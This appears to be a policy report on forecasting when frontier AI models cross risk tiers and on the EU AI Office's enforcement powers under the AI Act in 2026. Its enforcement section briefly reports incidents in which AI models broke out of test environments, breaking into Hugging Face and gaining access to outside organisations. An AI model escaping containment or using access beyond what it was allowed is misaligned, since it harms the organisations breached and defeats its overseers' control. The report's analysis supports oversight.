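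Todd's explanation is useful for anyone estimating a timeline. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings and may take equally long. A company whose model scores 4% on a test could easily make the same mistake when estimating how soon it will reach a tier set at 60%.

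Correcting for past errors can also make a forecast worse. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks rather good. However, METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime, and the revised guess might have been closer on the old kind of tasks, which Cotra had warned would be hard to extend.

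### How much warning companies have given

Companies' public warnings before they reached a new tier mostly lacked dates, and none gave a numerical probability.

| Tier | Warning | Crossing | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, mainly for chemical and biological weapons | February 2025: a substantial probability that the next model would need them | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 3 months |
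| OpenAI's "High" level in biology | February 2025: models were close to the level and likely to reach it soon | July 2025, ChatGPT Agent | 5 months |
| OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity | December 2025: OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach it | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 months |

All three warnings were right, but they came when the companies were already testing models near the threshold, so they were closer to reports than forecasts. A few months is enough time to finish safeguards that are nearly ready, but not to build better security from scratch.

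Anthropic also had a much earlier warning. In July 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, AI systems might supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards 22 months later, slightly before that window opened. Amodei was predicting a capability rather than the date Anthropic would activate ASL-3, but a forecast this rough would have been good enough to plan around. Anthropic first published a description of ASL-3 two months after the testimony, but still narrowed the security standard shortly before having to apply it. Earlier warning doesn't help if a company starts preparing late or finds the work harder than it expected.

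These crossings are imperfect tests of a forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI acted as a precaution, so the dates depend on how cautious the companies were as well as on what their models could do.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A target is easier to hit than a forecast, since the company works towards it and judges the result itself. OpenAI has also set March 2028 as the date for a full automated researcher, so it can evidently put dates on abilities that matter for loss of control, even though its public framework gives no such dates.

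The next threshold crossing may be hard to recognise even afterwards, so a forecast of it may be impossible to score. Naam writes that Anthropic expects to soon reach the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress, which is close to one of its published thresholds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a large amount of internal evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

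### Are the forecasts good enough to guide safeguards?

The case against relying on these forecasts is strong. The standard trend was off by almost a factor of two within 20 months, experts misjudged the timing of a biological milestone by years, and benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on real work. A company could also use an official-looking estimate of 21 months as a reason to delay its preparations.

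However, a company needs to know when to start building the security for a tier, not the date its models will reach it. Suppose that in March 2025 a company was three doublings below a tier and needed nine months to build that security. Its models then improved at the faster pace and reached the tier after 11 months.

| What the company planned for | Start of work | Security ready | Delay after the crossing |
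|---|---|---|---|
| The central estimate, 21 months | Month 12 | Month 21 | 10 months |
| The early end of the statistical interval, 16 months | Month 7 | Month 16 | 5 months |
| The pace of the 2024 models, 14 months | Month 5 | Month 14 | 3 months |
| A deliberately fast case, 10 months | Month 1 | Month 10 | None |

The wide range is the better forecast here, but only if it includes progress faster than anything in the data. The company has to add that case itself, because the error bars of a fitted trend will not include it. Stating its assumptions also helps the company notice early that progress is faster than it planned for.

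A more careful forecast, however, does not change the decision when preparation takes 18 months and the early end of every honest range is five months. A company would do better to begin its slowest security work without waiting for an estimate. Forecasts are most useful for measures that take a few months to a year, and for deciding which of several risks to prepare for first. On balance, the record supports using ranges to bring preparations forward, but gives very little support to using them to justify a delay.

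### When frequent checks can make up for a poor forecast

A company that tests its models often can react to what it finds instead of relying on a prediction. This works if it notices the approach of a tier early enough to finish its preparations. The level at which it has to start is:

level at which to start = tier ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

For a tier at 160 hours:

| Preparation time | Start at, if doubling takes 3.6 months | Start at, if doubling takes 7 months |
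|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 132 hours | 145 hours |
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 9 months | 28 hours | 66 hours |
| 13 months | 13 hours | 44 hours |

The pace of progress hardly matters for a filter that takes a month to adapt, and regular checks can replace most of the forecast. But if security takes 13 months to put in place, the company has to start when its model is at less than a tenth of the tier's threshold, and it would start far too late if it assumed the slower pace. It therefore still needs a forecast to decide which check result should prompt it to start.

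Checks during training can also catch a jump between two models. At the current pace, a model that comes six months after its predecessor will have about three times the time horizon. If a test halfway through training shows that the new model is improving faster than planned, the company can pause the run. Pausing makes up for a bad forecast because it stops the model from getting closer to the tier while the company catches up. The pause has to last as long as the remaining work takes. A company will probably accept a two-week pause, but it will be much less willing to accept a nine-month one with competitors close behind.

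Checks help little when a safeguard, such as protection against theft of the model's parameters, must be in place before training starts. By the time a test shows that the model has reached the tier, thieves may already have had weeks to copy it. Checks also fail when the ability appears late, for example during reinforcement learning or once the model gets better tools, because earlier results will have looked reassuring. And a quick test with weak elicitation can miss an ability at every checkpoint. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model carefully, so a company that wants fast answers during training has to accept rougher ones.

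## Who checks the assessments and forecasts, and what can the AI Office do?

The AI Office is the main outside check on companies' risk assessments and timeline estimates, because it receives the full documents and the public does not. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. It can easily see that an estimate is missing, but it would struggle to fine a company for that alone, since the duty to forecast comes from the Code, not the AI Act. So far, officials have spoken publicly about pursuing security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but not forecasting.

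### Checks inside the company

Employees of the company that made a forecast are usually the first to check it. Under Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, a signatory must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Risk owners manage the risk directly, while assurance staff check whether the company's processes are adequate. The company must describe this division of responsibilities in its Framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power.

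The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how companies should interpret this Commitment and gives them a checklist. It is about responsibilities rather than forecasting, but a company could divide its forecasting work the same way. The team that plans training runs would make the estimates, and assurance staff would later compare them with what happened. The chapter does not require that comparison, but assurance staff could make it long before the AI Office had enough information to do so.

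### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025. But for the first year, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains, the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines. It now has four main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

| Article | Power | Possible use |
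|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for internal forecasts or the results of quick checks |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Test whether the model has already reached a higher risk tier |
| 93 | Require mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Take a model off the EU market if its risks are out of control |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a company that failed to assess its risks |

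The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined wherever it is headquartered, as long as it offers its model in the EU.

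The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model, or for answering a request for information falsely, incompletely or misleadingly, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This gives the AI Office an indirect way to enforce honest forecasting. For example, a company might write in its Framework that the next cyber tier is two years away, while its own researchers expect to reach it in six months. The AI Office could formally request the internal forecasts if it needed them to judge whether the company was complying with Article 55. If the company then hid them, it would risk a fine under the Act, even if the original estimate broke no rule.

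The Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. It has warned companies outside the Code that they may receive more evaluation requests across "the entire model lifecycle", which would include training. A company could object that the Act does not yet cover a model still in training.

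Orders are harder to use for systemic risk than for the Act's other rules. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with Article 53, on transparency and copyright, but gives it no equivalent power for Article 55, on systemic risk. The Commission can require mitigations against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", so it would struggle to use this power to make a company write a better forecast.

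Cornelißen explains that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the company before issuing an order. In that dialogue, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. For example, the Code leaves it to the company whether to test its models more often during training, but this would become a legal duty if the company offered to do it and the Commission accepted the offer as part of the company's mitigations.

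The *Digital Omnibus on AI* did not delay any of these powers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time helps a frontier developer little, because it will have released newer models since August 2025, and its Framework and timeline estimates have to cover the whole company.

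### What would count as a breach?

The Commission can fine a company for infringing the AI Act, intentionally or negligently. Breaking the Code is not in itself an infringement, because the Code is only one way to show compliance with the Act. But a signatory that ignores a measure can no longer rely on the Code to show that it fulfils the corresponding duty. The AI Office can then ask how else the company fulfils that duty, and can act if the answer is inadequate.

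The consequences therefore depend on how closely a measure is tied to Article 55. The answers in this table are a reading of the two texts, since no court has ruled on any of these cases:

| What the company does | Does it break the Code? | Could the Commission fine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no timeline estimate | Yes | Unlikely for this alone |
| Gives an estimate without reasons | Yes | Unlikely for this alone |
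| Makes a careful estimate that proves wrong | No | No |
| Sets no trigger points during development | Yes | Possibly, if it also failed to assess risks from development |
| Releases a model without a full assessment | Yes | Yes, unless it assessed the risks adequately in another way |
| Misleads the AI Office in reply to a formal request | Not necessarily | Yes |

The AI Office could still use a missing estimate to support a larger case against a company. If the company released a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready, the Office could argue that the company failed to mitigate the risk partly because it never estimated when the risk would arise. Signing the Code can help a company, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

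It is much harder to prove that an estimate is poor than that it is missing. Suppose a company forecasts a 10% chance of reaching its next risk tier within nine months, and reaches it after eight. The forecast may still have been sound, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

More forecasts would make the test stronger. Seven well-known developers have signed the safety chapter, and each needs at least four estimates, or 28 in all. If every estimate gave a date by which the developer saw a 10% chance of reaching the tier, and the forecasts were sound and independent, developers would reach about three of the 28 tiers by those dates. They would reach eight or more only about once in 200 times. But the forecasts would not be fully independent, because a single unexpected advance in training methods could lead many developers to reach their tiers early, so eight early arrivals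 might only show that the whole industry had failed to foresee the same advance.

The AI Office would do better to examine how a company made its estimate. The standard is what the company could "reasonably foresee", so the best evidence against the company would be its own records, such as a test result it ignored or a planned training run it left out. Few outsiders know about such things. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which may be its best chance of learning that a company's real forecast differs from the one in its Framework.

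### A proposal to combine companies' forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute gave a presentation on forecasting to the Signatory Taskforce on 27 March 2026. Participants discussed an idea in which companies would answer a set of questions twice a year, and the organisers would anonymise the answers and combine them into an aggregate forecast. Signatories asked how often they would have to take part and what this would mean for their compliance.

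The Code lets each company define its own tiers, so two companies may both predict that they will reach their next cyber tier in a year and mean very different things. If both had to answer the same question, such as when a model would complete a particular kind of 40-hour hacking task, the AI Office could compare their forecasts and later check them.

Running the survey twice a year is reasonable, because at the current pace of progress the results of an annual survey could be badly out of date before the next one. Companies could answer the questions when they update their Model Reports every six months.

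The compliance question is harder because a combined industry forecast does not show when a particular company will reach its own next tier. A company whose model is six months ahead of its competitors' should expect to reach a tier before the group does. Taking part in the forecast could therefore support a company's own estimate but not replace it.

The method of combining the answers also matters, because the median is harder to manipulate than the mean. Suppose seven companies predict that they will have a model capable of a certain task in 6, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 30 months. The median is 12 months and the mean is about 14. If the company that answered 30 months said 60 instead, perhaps because it wanted regulators to worry less, the mean would rise to about 18 months but the median would stay at 12.

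However, the danger begins when the first company reaches the level, which in this example is after six months. Publishing the lowest answer would be more useful for planning but could reveal who gave it, since seven companies is a small group and competitors often know who is ahead. The organisers could reduce this risk by asking every company when it expects the first model from any developer to reach the level, because the answers would reveal less about each company's own plans.

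Anonymity would probably make companies more candid, but it would prevent the AI Office from using the answers to judge any one of them. A company that gave a careless answer would face no consequences. The survey would be most useful as a reference point. If the combined forecast for a capability was 12 months and one company forecast four years for a similar tier in its Framework, the AI Office would have a good reason to ask that company to explain the difference.

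The AI Office has not announced a decision on the proposal. CADE's account of the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covers monitoring, competitors' models and copyright, but not forecasting.

### When a competitor releases an unsafe model

At the July meeting, the AI Office and the signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company under its Framework to relax its usual safeguards, or go ahead with a more capable model, if a competitor has released a model that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is widely available, another model with it adds little danger. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

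The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with cyberattacks, strict filters on a second model will not stop many attackers. But the reasoning can go wrong even when every company applies it honestly.

Suppose a company will accept a model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. A competitor's unprotected model adds 0.5 points. The company's model would have added 0.5 points on its own, but because attackers already have the competitor's, it adds 0.05. The company releases it with weak safeguards. Then the competitor fixes its model. The company's model is now the easiest one to misuse and accounts for almost all of the 0.5 points, although nothing about it has changed. The competitor could also have justified delaying its fix by pointing to the company's model, and then neither would have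 had a reason to act first.

A sensible clause would expire when the competitor's model stops being available or becomes safer. It should also require the company to show that the competitor's model provides the same capability, because a rumour or a high benchmark score would be a poor reason to remove safeguards. CADE does not report that the AI Office set conditions this specific, and companies could disagree about what counts as "exceptional circumstances". Rivals routinely release new models in a competitive market, so the limit will have little effect unless the AI Office is willing to reject a company's claim that a particular release was exceptional.

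These clauses also make timeline estimates less useful for preparation. If a competitor's release can lower the safeguards a company needs at its next tier, the AI Office may know when the company will reach that tier but not which safeguards will be in place.

At the same meeting, the AI Office gave a presentation on analysing real-world use, and it soon made monitoring one of the subjects of its formal requests.

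### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to security advice from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. It did not send these questions to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than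 30 companies about copyright.

All of these subjects are in the safety chapter, and two are closely related to lifecycle assessment. A company that gives evaluators little access, or does not monitor how people use its model, will struggle to notice that its earlier assessment was wrong. Virkkunen did not mention trigger points or timeline estimates, but the requests are not public, so they may contain questions she did not describe.

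The summer's security incidents soon dominated enforcement. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. This testing gives EU officials evidence about advanced models that does not depend on the companies' own reports.

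In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

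According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies by early December and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These cases could decide how much legal force the rules on assessment during development have. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers have replied that the Act exempts research and that both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question, whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

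The companies' argument is strongest for a model they had never released and weaker for one already on the market, because the Commission considers everything a company later does with a marketed model to be part of the same lifecycle. This could matter in OpenAI's case. The Next Web reports that two models took part in the breach, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, but OpenAI says a research model that it used only internally had the broadest role.

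If the Commission's view prevails, companies will have a legal reason to test models for dangerous abilities before giving them tools or letting them run unattended, whether or not the companies have signed the Code. If the companies' view prevails, checks before release will depend much more on the Code, which signatories can leave at any time. Neither outcome would make timeline estimates compulsory.

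### Does the AI Office have enough people and expertise?

In July 2026, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to The Next Web. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had asked for a safety unit of 100. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but the Office appears to have far fewer staff than the chairs thought it needed. The unit has about five people for each of the seven best-known signatories, and it also has to deal with companies that did not sign.

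That is probably enough to review the forecasts on paper. A small team could read 28 estimates in a few days. Without access to a model, it could check that each risk has an estimate, compare the assumed pace of progress with public trends, look for contradictions with the development plans in the Model Reports, and see whether the company has changed its tiers since the last version.

Checking the assessments takes far more work. METR needs one to two weeks to evaluate a single model carefully, and covers only some of the risks in the Code. Testing for biological risks requires different experts from testing for cyber offence. The AI Office could not repeat every company's full assessment, so it has to choose a few models and otherwise rely on the companies' documents. It can hire independent experts and use ENISA's results, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.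 These arrangements help most with cyber offence, where public officials already have relevant skills, and less with loss of control, where the companies often hold the best evidence.

The Office also needs people who follow the pace of AI progress. The chairs found in 2025 that nobody there had this job. Without its own view of the trends, the Office can't judge which of two companies is more likely to be right when they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's proposal would provide some of that knowledge cheaply, which is a good reason to adopt it even if it doesn't improve compliance.

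### Changing the Code

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It can propose updates sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with enforcement. As of early December 2026, it had not announced a revision of the rules on trigger points or timeline estimates.

Issuing guidance would be quicker than changing the Code. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 interprets a few short measures in detail, and a similar report on forecasting could recommend common questions for all companies. But guidance could not add duties. The AI Office would have to change the Code to do that and invite companies to sign again, and any company that disliked the stricter forecasting rules could refuse.
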